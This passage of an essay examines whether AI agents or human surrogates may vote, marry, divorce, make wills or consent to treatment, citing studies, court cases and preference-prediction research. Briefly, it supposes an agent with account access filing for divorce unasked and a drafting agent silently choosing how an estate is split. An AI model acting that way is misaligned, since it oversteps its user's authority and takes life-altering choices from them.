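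Gemini's advice matched the formula for just under 70 per cent of people. Slightly more than half would have voted for a party closer to their views on the three issues if they had followed its advice, and about 12 per cent would have voted for one further away. The gains were largest among people with little interest in politics or little formal education, who are also the least likely to use existing voting-advice websites. Three issues are a thin basis for a vote, as Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge, since people also care about competence, honesty and whether a party can win.

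Gemini's advice also favoured the far-right AfD, which it recommended to 29 per cent of the sample. The formula recommended the AfD to about 20 per cent, and only 15 per cent had voted for it. The comparison with the formula is more informative because both used the same people's answers. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to voters whom the formula had matched with other parties on the right. Atkinson and Saproza suggest several possible causes, such as how often each party appears in the training data, but can't tell which is responsible.

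### When millions of agents make the same mistake

A high accuracy score is weak evidence that software would get an election right. Suppose ten million people hold a referendum, and 5.1 million want Yes and 4.9 million want No. They all let an agent vote for them, and every agent runs on the same model.

| Model | Yes voters cast as No | No voters cast as Yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 0 | Yes wins, 5.10m to 4.90m |
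| 80% right, errors even | 1.02m | 0.98m | Yes wins, 5.06m to 4.94m |
| 80% right, errors tilted | 1.10m | 0.90m | No wins, 5.10m to 4.90m |
| 99% right, all errors one way | 0.102m | 0 | No wins, 5.002m to 4.998m |

In both 80 per cent cases, the model predicts two million votes incorrectly. When its error rate is the same for Yes and No voters, nearly all the errors cancel out. When it is wrong about 21.6 per cent of Yes voters and 18.4 per cent of No voters, the result flips. In the last row, it is wrong about only one Yes voter in fifty and predicts every No vote correctly, but the result still flips.

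If a share *p* of the voters want Yes, and the model casts the wrong vote for a fraction *a* of them and a fraction *b* of the No voters, the share of Yes votes cast is *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*. The result depends much more on how *a* compares with *b* than on the size of either.

If ten million agents made mistakes independently and equally often in each direction, chance would typically move the total by only about 1,300 votes, which matters only in a near tie. Errors with a shared cause all push the total the same way, so adding more voters doesn't dilute them.

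Qi and colleagues measured errors of this shared kind. They ran Claude five times for each voter, and its answer was the same every time for more than 99 per cent of voters, so taking the majority answer corrected almost nothing. Claude underestimated men's support for the Democrats by 8.5, 9.4 and 10.6 points in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 elections, and overestimated women's support in all three. It predicted a gender gap about three times the real one. Given only a voter's gender, it predicted the same vote for every man and the same vote for every woman in all 20 repetitions. Removing gender from the full profile cut the largest gender error by 42 per cent without making individual predictions significantly less accurate, so giving the model more information about a person can make it rely more on a stereotype.

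Much of this cancelled out in the total, leaving Claude with an overall error of 3.1 points for 2020. An error of that size towards Remain would have changed the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which 51.9 per cent voted to leave the European Union.

Instructing the model to be fair can increase its errors. When Qi and colleagues asked it not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community, Claude's worst error for a racial group in 2020 doubled, from 12.4 to 25.8 points. That figure is for Native Americans, and the sample included only 89 of them, but the instruction led to a similar increase for a different group in 2012.

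Using several competing models, as in Hidalgo's marketplace, should help somewhat but can't fully solve the problem, because Claude and Llama come from different companies and still exaggerated the differences between men and women in the same direction.

Human voters can also share a mistake, as when millions believe the same false story, but opponents can hear the story and rebut it during the campaign. An AI model may be biased without anyone outside the company that makes it knowing, and even the company may not know. Britain lets one human proxy vote for at most four people, whereas a popular AI model that voted for its users would in effect be a proxy for millions.

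### Secrecy, bribes and equal votes

Better models might shrink these errors. Other objections would remain even if a model were never wrong.

The secret ballot protects voters partly because they can't prove how they voted. A man who bullies his wife into promising her vote, or a buyer who pays for one, can't verify that he got it. An agent that votes would probably keep a record, which a buyer could ask to see. The buyer could even pay once for a change to the agent's settings and get the vote at every later election. Deleting the record would make vote buying harder, but then the user couldn't check how the agent voted either.

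Postal voting already has part of this weakness, since someone can pressure a voter at home as they fill in the ballot. An *Opinion on the Electoral Law* of the United Kingdom, in a database of Mexico's Electoral Tribunal, concludes that secrecy is virtually impossible to guarantee when people vote unsupervised. It leaves each country to weigh that risk against higher turnout. If people voted through an AI agent, the company that runs it might also know how they voted.

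The other difference from shareholder votes is that each voter is meant to have an equal say. Crimestoppers' *Your vote is yours alone* notes that voting twice is illegal in Britain, except as a formally appointed proxy. The exception is tolerable because the second ballot is supposed to express somebody else's choice. If agents voted, each person would still have one ballot, but some ballots would match their owners' views better than others. The Brazilian models did better for college graduates, which suggests that graduates might benefit more. Richer users might also pay for an agent that represented their views more accurately.

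### Non-voters and people without capacity

Keeping the decision personal leaves some people without any vote. A man with severe dementia may still be on the register, but if he can no longer choose, no one else may choose for him. Boni-Saenz counts voting among the personal decisions through which people exercise basic human capabilities, but discusses surrogates in detail only for divorce, wills and health care. The argument about Joe Garrett's will would carry over to elections, since barring a surrogate only guarantees that the man does not vote.

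The argument is strong, because his daughter may know that he voted for the same party for fifty years, and she would probably predict his vote more accurately than any language model. But other people have a stake in his vote that they don't have in his medical care. Because the ballot is secret, nobody could tell whether she had cast the vote he would have chosen or simply voted twice.

Many eligible voters do not vote. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) examines letting AI represent them. It reports that under some alternatives to majority voting, inaccurate AI estimates of the missing votes had no significant effect on the consistency of the results. These methods also did more than majority voting to preserve winning projects that would have lost without the AI votes. The findings are encouraging for a city choosing a set of projects to fund, but less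 useful for a referendum, which has only two options and one winner.

Qi and colleagues excluded people who had not voted, as did Atkinson and Saproza, because there was no vote to compare with the model's answer. The accuracy figures therefore come only from voters, but the proposal is to use the software for people who don't vote. Those people may differ from voters of the same age, education and opinions. Some of them also abstain on purpose, and any vote a model cast for them would be wrong.

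## Marriage, divorce and wills

German and French citizens cannot send a proxy to their own wedding, although British voters can appoint one to vote for them. Some legal systems allow it. In 2003, the father of an American soldier in Iraq asked Dean Knapton, a lawyer in Montana, whether his son could marry an Italian girlfriend by proxy. Knapton found that Montana law allowed a couple to marry even if neither of them attended. The Flathead Beacon's *Double Proxy Weddings Boom in the Flathead* (2012) reports that more and more people approached him after that first wedding, many from the armed forces.

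### Marrying through a stand-in

Under the Montana Code's *Solemnization and registration*, someone who cannot attend their wedding may authorise a third person in writing to act as proxy. The officiant must be satisfied that the absent person cannot be there and has consented to the marriage. If the officiant has doubts, the couple can ask a district court for permission to marry by proxy. In a double-proxy wedding, the bride and groom each appoint a proxy, and the two proxies take their places at the ceremony.

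Both partners also sign the marriage licence application, so each has named the other before the stand-ins act. In 2007, the Montana Legislature's *An Act Revising Requirements for a Proxy Marriage* added a requirement that one partner be on active military duty or live in Montana. The Montana Code as published in 2026 lists no amendment to the section since 2019.

Demand for double proxy weddings in Montana jumped when the pandemic stopped people from travelling. KTVH's *Double proxy marriages are on the rise in Montana* puts the number at about 1,200 in 2019, 4,200 in 2020 and 4,300 in 2021. California, Colorado and Texas also allow proxy weddings, but according to KMON's *It's only legal in four states and Montana is one of them*, at least one partner has to be in the state. American immigration law does not treat a couple who married apart as spouses until they have consummated the marriage.

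The Catholic Church also accepts proxies, on tighter conditions. Under canon 1105 of the Church's law, the absent partner must sign a document authorising the proxy to marry one specific person on their behalf. The absent partner must choose the proxy, who can't delegate the role. A priest or two witnesses must also sign, unless the document counts as authentic in civil law. Except in cases of necessity, the wedding also needs permission from the local bishop or an equivalent authority.

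Suppose Marco, who is working in Manila, gives his brother a mandate to marry Elena on his behalf in Rome on Saturday. On Friday night Marco changes his mind and revokes the mandate, but his brother's phone is off. The next morning the brother exchanges vows with Elena in Marco's name. Under canon 1105 Marco and Elena are not married, even though neither she nor the brother knew about the revocation. The result would be the same if Marco had lost his reason on Friday night instead of revoking the mandate.

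Commercial law treats a late change of mind differently. If Marco had sent his brother to buy a car and then called it off, and the dealer had no way of knowing, Marco might well have to pay. The canon does not give Elena the same protection, because Marco's consent has to exist at the moment of the wedding. His brother can only convey that consent, which Marco has withdrawn, and has none of his own to give.

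German courts make the same distinction when deciding whether to recognise a proxy marriage made abroad. They generally recognise it if the stand-in only declared the absent partner's choice, and refuse if the stand-in chose the spouse.

Under these rules, a person cannot give an AI agent standing authority to marry them to whoever it judges most compatible, as they could to buy any flight under $300. Canon law requires a named spouse, and an officiant in Montana would struggle to find that the absent partner had consented to the marriage. Software could not act as the stand-in anyway, since Montana requires a "third person" and canon law requires a proxy who acts personally.

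None of these rules stops an agent from helping with courtship by finding matches, writing the first message or suggesting a good moment to propose. But under canon 1098, a marriage is invalid if someone deceived one partner, in order to obtain their consent, about a quality of the other that could gravely disturb their life together. An agent that falsely tells a woman that a man wants children might cause that problem, though one that only makes his messages wittier is unlikely to. The canon does not specify who must have told the lie, so it could arguably cover one that the man never knew about. However, it also requires malice, and it is unclear whether software is capable of that.

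### Divorce through a guardian

In *In Re the Marriage of Denowh* (2003), the Montana Supreme Court refused to let a guardian end a marriage. Judy Deck, the guardian of George Denowh, had obtained a divorce for him, and the court reversed it after his wife, Agnes, appealed. Montana does let two strangers stand in for a couple at their wedding, but the strangers only carry out a choice the couple have already made, whereas Deck was making the choice for George.

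For a long time, most American courts that considered the question agreed with Montana. An early and much-cited example is *Worthy v. Worthy*, which the Supreme Court of Georgia decided in 1867. Mary Worthy married Leonard in 1858. By late 1865 she was severely mentally ill, and he sent her to an asylum near Milledgeville. According to Boni-Saenz, her father, Nathan Respass, then sued for divorce on her behalf, alleging that Leonard had committed adultery many times while she was away.

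Judge Harris called the right to sue for divorce "strictly personal to the party aggrieved". Mary might have chosen to forgive her husband, and neither her father nor a friend could know whether she would have. If she had asked for a divorce during a lucid interval, the case could have gone ahead in her own name. Harris accepted that the outcome might be deplorable, but pointed out that Respass could have Leonard prosecuted, since adultery was a crime.

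This reasoning made most sense when courts granted a divorce only if one spouse had wronged the other. The wronged spouse could sue or forgive, and it is hard to see how anyone can forgive on another person's behalf. States gradually introduced no-fault divorce, and Boni-Saenz notes that all fifty had it by 2010. A spouse now generally needs to show only that the marriage has broken down. This change weakened Harris's argument but did not defeat it, because people may still want to stay married for religious reasons or out of love.

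Peggy Ruvalcaba's case shows how a ban on guardians filing for divorce could leave someone in danger. She fell from a horse in Arizona in February 1989 and came out of a coma with amnesia and other impairments. That August, while she was in hospital, her mother and guardian, Betty Stubblefield, filed for divorce on her behalf. Stubblefield alleged that Peggy's husband, Francisco, had physically abused her several times and threatened to take their five-year-old son to Mexico. Francisco admitted to some of the violence and blamed his drinking, but said he loved his wife and hoped the family could reunite.

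The trial judge in *Ruvalcaba by Stubblefield v. Ruvalcaba* dismissed a guardian's petition for divorce on behalf of an adult. Arizona gave guardians the same powers that parents have over a minor child. The judge reasoned that a child who marries is no longer under parental control, so a parent can never seek a divorce for a child, and a guardian therefore can't seek one for an adult. In 1993, the Arizona Court of Appeals disagreed because it thought this took a loose comparison too literally. Guardians in Arizona could already refuse medical treatment for someone, which is also an extremely personal decision. Quoting an earlier Washington State case, the court added that a ban gives the healthy spouse "absolute, final control over the marriage". Montana's judges later accepted the trial judge's argument.

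The judges required Stubblefield to use substituted judgment, which means deciding as her daughter Peggy would have decided, rather than by her own view of what was good for Peggy. She also had to prove Peggy's wishes by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. She and others could testify about what Peggy had told them before the accident. Francisco objected that a guardian might have ulterior motives. The judges agreed, but replied that a husband might have them too, such as money or his immigration status. In a separate opinion, Judge Fidel noted that guardians who could not prove what the person wanted had other options, including a protective order, a legal separation or control of the person's property.

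Donald Luster, a retired radiation specialist in Connecticut, was also in financial danger. A doctor had suspected Alzheimer's disease by March 2005. In 2007, an adviser at the couple's bank suggested that Donald give his wife, Gloria, power of attorney, and drew up the document even though a colleague had warned him by email that something might be wrong with Donald. Over the next 17 months, the couple's savings and investments fell from about $526,000 to $108,000, according to the trial decision in *Gloria Luster v. Donald Luster et al*. Gloria's accounting listed $88,415 in cash, $86,622 on credit cards and $49,435 for one of the couple's sons, with little explanation.

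In February 2009 a court made two of Donald's daughters his conservators, Connecticut's term for guardians. Gloria sued for a legal separation within days, and the daughters responded by asking for a divorce on his behalf. If they hadn't, she could have withdrawn her case at any time and stayed married on the old terms.

In *Luster v. Luster* (2011), the Connecticut Appellate Court allowed the daughters' claim on more technical grounds than Arizona's. People with a conservator keep every right that the court has not expressly assigned to the conservator, so Donald still had the right to seek a divorce. But he could normally sue only through a representative, so the right would have been worthless if his representatives could not use it.

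The judges also noted that Connecticut requires someone with a conservator to get the conservator's written consent before marrying, but has no similar statute restricting divorce. Under the consent rule, the person still chooses whom to marry, and the conservator can only veto the marriage.

The daughters won the point of law, but that July the trial court decreed a legal separation rather than a divorce. It gave Donald all of a $100,000 settlement from the bank and mortgages worth $165,000 on two properties. Connecticut's Supreme Court agreed to review the daughters' right to file, but Boni-Saenz reports that the court dismissed the appeal in 2012 because of a missing brief.

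In *Karbin v. Karbin* (2012), the Illinois Supreme Court moved further from the idea that only the spouse can choose to divorce. Marcia Karbin suffered brain damage in a car accident in 1997. Her husband, Jan, cared for her at home for seven years, until his Parkinson's disease made that impossible and her daughter Kara took over as guardian. Jan filed for divorce in 2007, and Kara filed a counterclaim for Marcia. After Kara demanded financial documents, Jan withdrew his petition and argued that the counterclaim had to fail too, because a 1986 Illinois ruling prevented guardians from starting a divorce. Kara had found a deed that described Jan and another woman as a married couple. Jan said the woman was his live-in carer and he hadn't known what the deed said.

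The judges unanimously overruled the 1986 decision. Illinois already allowed guardians to end life support or to seek a person's sterilisation. The judges reasoned that those decisions can rarely be undone, whereas a divorced couple may be able to remarry. They concluded that a guardian must be able to act in all personal matters or in none. But before filing for divorce, the guardian has to persuade a judge, by clear and convincing evidence, that divorce is in the person's best interests. According to a later opinion from the Illinois Courts, the legislature put this ruling into statute in 2014.

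The comparison with life support is a good answer to the claim that divorce is uniquely personal. The point about remarriage is weaker, since a former spouse may be dead, unwilling or married to someone else. "All or none" also goes too far, because it would let guardians choose someone's spouse, which none of these courts proposed. A better reason to treat divorce differently from marriage is that the healthy spouse can already end the marriage alone. A ban on guardians seeking divorce therefore leaves only the incapacitated spouse with no way out of the marriage, a problem that doesn't exist before a wedding.

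Illinois and Arizona also differ over how much the person's own wishes matter. Stubblefield could not succeed without evidence of what Peggy wanted, and the Arizona judges did not decide what should happen when there is no such evidence. An Illinois judge can approve a divorce for someone whose wishes nobody knows. That protects more people from abuse, but makes it easier to end a marriage the person would have wanted to keep.

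Boni-Saenz found in 2013 that most courts still barred guardians from filing for divorce. Counts of the exceptions vary. *Does a Guardian Have the Power to File a Divorce Petition?*, a law firm's summary of a 2011 Vermont ruling, reports that the judges found only two states, Arizona and Washington, that allowed it without a clear statute. The Illinois judges also cited New Mexico, Oregon and Texas.

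A healthy adult can file for divorce without a guardian, but might use an AI agent to help with the forms. In England, a spouse can now apply online by stating that the marriage has broken down irretrievably, and the court has to accept that statement. This makes filing easy enough that an agent with access to the right accounts could in principle apply without being asked. The applicant must normally wait 20 weeks before asking for a conditional order, and at least six more before asking for the final one. The agent could complete those steps too, so the delay helps only if one of the spouses notices what is happening.

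### Making a will

Courts have been slower to let anyone else make a person's will. The judges in Joe Garrett's case were following a general American rule, and the formal requirements for a will fit it. Boni-Saenz explains that the testator (the person making the will) must normally sign it personally, along with witnesses. Many states also accept an unwitnessed will in the testator's own handwriting.

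In England, under the Wills Act 1837, testators must sign in front of two witnesses, or confirm to them that an existing signature is theirs, and the witnesses then sign too. Someone else may sign for a testator who can't hold a pen, but only in the testator's presence and on their instructions. Like a proxy at a wedding, the helper only carries out a decision that someone else has made.

The main exceptions are for people who have lost capacity. The Uniform Probate Code is a model statute on inheritance and guardianship for American states. Before 1998, it allowed others to make almost any financial decision for someone without capacity, but not to make a will. The 1998 revision lets a conservator make or change a will with a court's approval. Few states have adopted this rule. Boni-Saenz counted five in 2013, and a few others allowed changes only for narrow tax reasons.

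In England, a special court called the Court of Protection can make a will for an adult who is unable to. It might do so for a woman whose only will leaves everything to a carer who has since stolen from her. Her attorney can ask the court for a new will but cannot make one. The judge decides in her best interests, considering her past wishes, feelings and values. Before the Mental Capacity Act came into force in 2007, judges instead tried to work out what the person would have put in the will. Under both the English system and the revised American code, another person can choose someone's heirs, but a private agent cannot do so without a judge.

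Some legislatures have also relaxed the requirement for paper. Nevada authorised electronic wills in 2001. The Uniform Electronic Wills Act of 2019, another American model statute, lets people sign a will electronically before two witnesses, and states that adopt it can let the witnesses attend by video. States including Utah, Colorado and Washington have adopted it. England accepted video witnessing for wills made between January 2020 and January 2024, but people still had to sign on paper.

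In May 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended allowing fully electronic wills. They would have to be made on a reliable system that links each signature to its signer and protects the document against tampering. The change needs an Act of Parliament. The commission also recommended abolishing the rule that marriage cancels an earlier will. Under that rule, someone who persuades a confused widower to marry them can take most of his children's inheritance without having to persuade him to change his will.

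An AI agent can't sign a will in ink, but it can click a button to sign an electronic one. This makes witnesses the important part of an electronic will. If two people have to watch the testator sign, an agent with the testator's password can't complete the will alone.

### Changing an inheritance without touching the will

In the United States, an agent can change who receives a person's life insurance and pension savings without changing the will, if that person has expressly granted the necessary powers. Joint bank accounts and trusts also bypass the will, because a joint account usually goes to the surviving owner and a trust pays out under its own terms.

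Suppose Ruth is a widow with two children, Ana and Ben. Her will leaves everything to them equally, and her retirement account and life insurance name them as equal beneficiaries. Ana gives up her job to look after Ruth. Ruth tells her niece and her lawyer that she now wants Ana to have three-quarters, but has a stroke and loses capacity before she can sign a new will. The niece holds a durable power of attorney that expressly allows her to create trusts and change beneficiaries.

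The niece can't rewrite the will, but she can make Ana the sole beneficiary of the retirement account and the insurance. She could also put the house and the savings into a trust that pays everything to Ana when Ruth dies. The table excludes tax, debts and fees. Each cell gives Ana's share, followed by Ben's.

| Asset | Value | Original plan | New beneficiary | New beneficiary and trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
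| House | $300,000 | $150,000 / $150,000 | $150,000 / $150,000 | $300,000 / $0 |
| Savings | $200,000 | $100,000 / $100,000 | $100,000 / $100,000 | $200,000 / $0 |
| Retirement account | $350,000 | $175,000 / $175,000 | $350,000 / $0 | $350,000 / $0 |
| Life insurance | $150,000 | $75,000 / $75,000 | $150,000 / $0 | $150,000 / $0 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $500,000 / $500,000 | $750,000 / $250,000 | $1,000,000 / $0 |

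Changing the beneficiary gives Ana the three-quarters that Ruth wanted. With the trust as well, Ruth's will would still leave everything to her children equally, but there would be nothing left to distribute.

The beneficiary change is probably lawful, because the power of attorney expressly covers it, the niece gains nothing, and Ruth had said what she wanted. The trust would be much harder to defend. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, agents must try to preserve the principal's estate plan as far as they know it, and Ruth never planned to disinherit Ben. He could sue the niece for breaching that duty, but the rule against making another person's will would not help him.

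The American Law Institute considered closing this gap. Its *Restatement* on trusts discusses a broader rule that would require a trust created by a surrogate to follow the person's existing will or, if there was none, the ordinary rules of inheritance. The Institute instead treated the ban on surrogate-made wills as a narrow rule based on "efficiency and tradition". Boni-Saenz doubts that it is efficient to let guardians do through a trust what they can't do through a will.

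Boni-Saenz disputes the idea that a will is special because it is a person's last statement about family and friends, whatever happens to the money. He argues that many people use standard forms, which contain little of their own voice, and that a trust can be just as expressive. His argument is persuasive for someone like Ruth, who can no longer write a will herself.

### What an AI agent may do

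An AI agent can still do most of the work around these decisions. For a wedding, it can fill in the licence application, book the venue and warn the couple before the licence expires. For a divorce, it can explain the options, collect bank statements, prepare the forms and, once the user approves them, file them. For a will, it can list the user's property, show what each person would receive, draft the text and arrange the witnesses. It can also remind the user to review the will after a birth or a divorce.

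Using software to draft a will does not invalidate it. People have long taken the wording of their wills from solicitors and printed forms. The testator has to know and approve the will's contents and then sign it properly.

Beneficiary forms need more care, because they often require no witnesses. If an agent finds a former husband still named on its user's life insurance, it should ask her before changing anything. She may have kept him as the beneficiary because he is raising their children.

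When instructions are vague, drafting can also turn into deciding. Suppose Ruth had never had the stroke and had asked an AI agent to write a new will that was "fair to the children". Equal shares could be fair, but so could a larger share for the daughter who gave up her job. If the agent picks one and produces a polished document, Ruth may sign it without realising there was a choice. That choice moves $250,000 of her estate from one child to the other, so the agent should show her both options, with the amounts, before drafting the will.

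## Consent to medical treatment

Consent to medical treatment is one of the easiest decisions to pass to someone else once a patient has lost capacity, even though treatment affects the body more directly than a will or a vote does. If a woman is in a coma, her husband can usually decide whether surgeons operate on her brain, and sometimes whether she goes on living, but in most American states nobody can make a will for her.

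One reason is that decisions about treatment often can't be delayed. If somebody dies without a will, inheritance law divides the estate by fixed rules, but no fixed rule can settle whether a surgeon should amputate a leg. Not treating the patient is also a choice, and it may kill them.

### Who decides, and when

Doctors who treat a capable adult without consent generally commit a legal wrong, even if the treatment works. Under the doctrine of informed consent, they must first explain what they propose, its important risks and the alternatives, including no treatment. The patient must be able to weigh this information and must decide freely. A capable patient can refuse for any reason, even if refusing will be fatal.

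People use an advance directive to record which treatments they would accept or refuse in future. It takes effect only after they lose capacity, and only in situations it covers. A health-care power of attorney also normally takes effect when the person loses capacity.

If a patient has done neither, the law often supplies a surrogate. Kerr and Gruben (2019), in *AIs as Substitute Decision-Makers*, describe a typical ranking, with the spouse first, then adult children, parents and siblings. If none of them will act, a court can appoint someone, possibly a stranger. England has no such ranking. Unless the patient has appointed an attorney or a court has appointed a deputy, doctors there decide in the patient's best interests after consulting the family.

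Patients who still have capacity have limited freedom to delegate medical decisions. In England, people can let an attorney manage their bank account while they are well, but a health-care attorney has no authority until the patient loses capacity. Even then, the attorney can refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the document appointing them expressly allows it. California is more permissive, since its standard form has a box that makes the agent's authority effective immediately. But the patient can dismiss the agent just by telling the doctor in charge.

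None of this allows a healthy person to leave consent to an AI agent. The agent could book the appointment, fill in the medical history and explain the consent form in plain language. But if it also ticked the box agreeing to surgery, the surgeon would not have informed consent, because the patient would not have heard the risks or agreed to them.

### Substituted judgment and best interests

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of S, a 26-year-old woman who collapses at home with a cardiac arrest. She survives, but lack of oxygen severely damages her brain. Six months later, doctors diagnose a persistent vegetative state, in which patients may open their eyes but show no awareness. She receives food and water artificially. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents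 disagree about what she would have wanted.

In much of the United States, her husband would be the surrogate, although her parents could challenge him in court. He would start with substituted judgment, which means trying to decide as S would have. Legal rules vary, but according to Kerr and Gruben, surrogates should look first for wishes the patient expressed while she had capacity. Perhaps S once visited an uncle on life support and said afterwards that she would never want to live like that. Her husband would then have to ask how seriously she meant it and whether the uncle's condition was anything like hers.

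If the person deciding for a patient can't find any statement of her wishes, he turns to her values and beliefs, such as her religion or how much her independence mattered to her. He is still trying to work out what she would choose, so his own religion should not affect the answer.

He considers S's best interests only if her wishes and values give no answer, and then he weighs the benefits and burdens of continued feeding. Feeding keeps S alive and preserves whatever small chance of recovery she has, but it also exposes her to infections and other complications, though she may never feel them. Someone who thinks life is valuable in itself will probably continue feeding, while someone who values life for its experiences may stop. The best-interests standard may therefore only shift the family's disagreement to the question of what makes life valuable.

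English law combines the two steps, so S's past wishes and values would count towards her best interests. It does the same when a court makes someone's will.

Substituted judgment is ambiguous when people would choose against their own values. Suppose a patient is so afraid of needles that she would refuse an injection she needs. A surrogate who only predicted her choice would refuse it too. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, argue that the surrogate should follow her deeper values and accept the injection. That seems humane, but it makes surrogates harder to check, because it is much easier to compare a prediction with what a patient says she would choose than with her deeper values.

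### When a surrogate's word is not enough

Nancy Cruzan was 25 when a car crash in Missouri left her in a persistent vegetative state in 1983. Her parents asked the hospital to stop feeding her through a tube. A former housemate testified that Cruzan had said she would not want to live unless she could live at least half normally. Missouri's highest court considered this unreliable and required clear and convincing evidence of Cruzan's own wishes.

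In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a state may require clear and convincing evidence of an incompetent patient's wishes before life-sustaining treatment is stopped. The majority reasoned that a mistaken decision to continue treatment can be corrected, but a mistaken decision to stop it cannot. More of Nancy Cruzan's friends then recalled remarks suggesting she would not have wanted treatment to continue, and a Missouri judge accepted the new evidence. Doctors removed her feeding tube, and she died that December. Many other states require less proof than Missouri.

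Organ donation raises a different difficulty because it benefits somebody else. In *Strunk v. Strunk* (1969), Kentucky's highest court let surgeons take a kidney from Jerry Strunk, a 27-year-old with a severe intellectual disability, for his brother Tommy, who was dying of kidney disease. The judges ruled four to three that the operation would be good for Jerry, who depended on Tommy emotionally. In 1975, the Wisconsin Supreme Court refused a similar request for a kidney from Richard Pescinski, a man with schizophrenia, because he had not consented and nobody had shown that he would benefit. English hospitals need a judge's approval before they take an organ from an adult who cannot consent.

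### How well surrogates predict patients' wishes

For most treatment, the law relies on surrogates to know what the patient would want, but they often do not. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical scenarios and surrogates guessed their answers. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and those who had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand were no more accurate than those who had not.

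*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), which reviews scenarios involving dementia and other cognitive impairment, found a similar median agreement between surrogates and patients of 71 per cent, with a range from 33 to 100 per cent. Its evidence on conversation is more encouraging. In one study it covers, from 1994, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. In another, from 1997, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about their values with a researcher.

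Such percentages can mislead when nearly all patients want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a 2013 study of stroke scenarios with the same main title as the earlier review, asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about a clot-dissolving drug. Surrogates were right in 192 cases, or 96 per cent. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so answering yes for every patient would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused.

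Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. If *o* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With *o* at 0.96 and *e* at about 0.951, kappa is 0.18. Over all four stroke scenarios, surrogates were right 76.5 per cent of the time, but kappa was never above 0.18.

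Many surrogates don't realise how little they know. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) asked 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over about their partners' preferences for the end of life. Depending on the question, between 35 and 81 per cent answered correctly. They averaged 1.9 correct answers out of three on medical treatment. Yet more than 80 per cent thought they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well. Still, the more confident respondents were more accurate.

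Some of the errors surrogates make probably come from their own preferences. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* describes an October 2026 study in which nearly 6,000 people considered what a surrogate should choose for an unconscious 85-year-old. Those who would want life-sustaining treatment themselves were more likely to recommend it. Support fell from 39.8 per cent for a patient with normal cognition to 21.5 per cent for one with dementia. Even when the patient had requested treatment in an advance directive, dementia reduced support by 18.6 percentage points. The patients were fictional, so real families might choose differently.

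Surrogates don't always try to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (2019) cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates, mostly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

### Algorithms that predict treatment preferences

A computer might predict patients' wishes as well as their families do, without knowing the patient, since families are right only about 68 per cent of the time. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) tested a single rule based on opinion surveys. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would not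 want it otherwise. It was right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 78.4 per cent for surrogates answering about the same scenarios. Both figures are higher than 68 per cent, probably because the comparison left out many of the harder scenarios.

That rule treats all patients alike. In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor that would account for differences between patients. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) explains, researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health and values, and about the treatment they would want in various situations. A doctor could then enter an unconscious patient's details, and the model would estimate how likely that patient was to want a given treatment.

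Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first patient preference predictor to use machine learning. With survey data from 1,811 Swiss people, they trained one model on demographics, another on information that health records usually contain, and a third on more detailed personal preferences. Each model predicted whether someone would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. The best model was 70.6 per cent accurate, and all three were more accurate than the participants' partners. However, Meier and colleagues, who used data from the same survey programme, found that 63 per cent of their sample wanted CPR, so predicting "yes" for everybody would have been right about 63 per cent of the time.

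Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version in 2024. They would fine-tune a large language model (train it further) on text by or about one patient, such as emails, social media posts, health records, and answers to questionnaires about treatment. Developers could give medical answers more weight than, say, shopping history by showing the model those answers more often. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how they would want others to reach the decision (including how much to involve the family), and how certain they would be about both.

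In S's case, a predictor based on demographics might indicate that most young women like her would not want tube feeding, while the personalised predictor might use her own writing to predict that she would. A personal AI agent that had handled her email for years would already have access to much of this material.

The same group had not completed and formally tested a prototype by April 2026. As grounds for optimism, Earp and colleagues cite a study that used two-hour interviews to simulate 1,052 people. The simulations matched people's survey answers with about 85 per cent accuracy. Earp and colleagues suggest that a medical version with that accuracy would do much better than most surrogates. But the 85 per cent is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people gave the same answer 80 per cent of the time, the simulations would have matched their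 answers only 68 per cent of the time, which is no more accurate than surrogates.

### An AI agent in advance care planning

Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a personal AI agent in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*. Fifteen people over 40 in Singapore trained ACPAgent, a system running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to speak for them if they lost capacity. They told it which daily activities and goals of care mattered to them, and rated from 1 to 10 how they would trade a longer life against pain and against cost.

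Participants then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, with relatives arguing about what to do. In each, participants first decided whether they would want CPR. ACPAgent then answered yes or no with reasons, and participants said whether they agreed and what it had missed. Their latest answers were added to the prompt for the next scenario, so "training" the agent changed the text given to the model but not the model itself.

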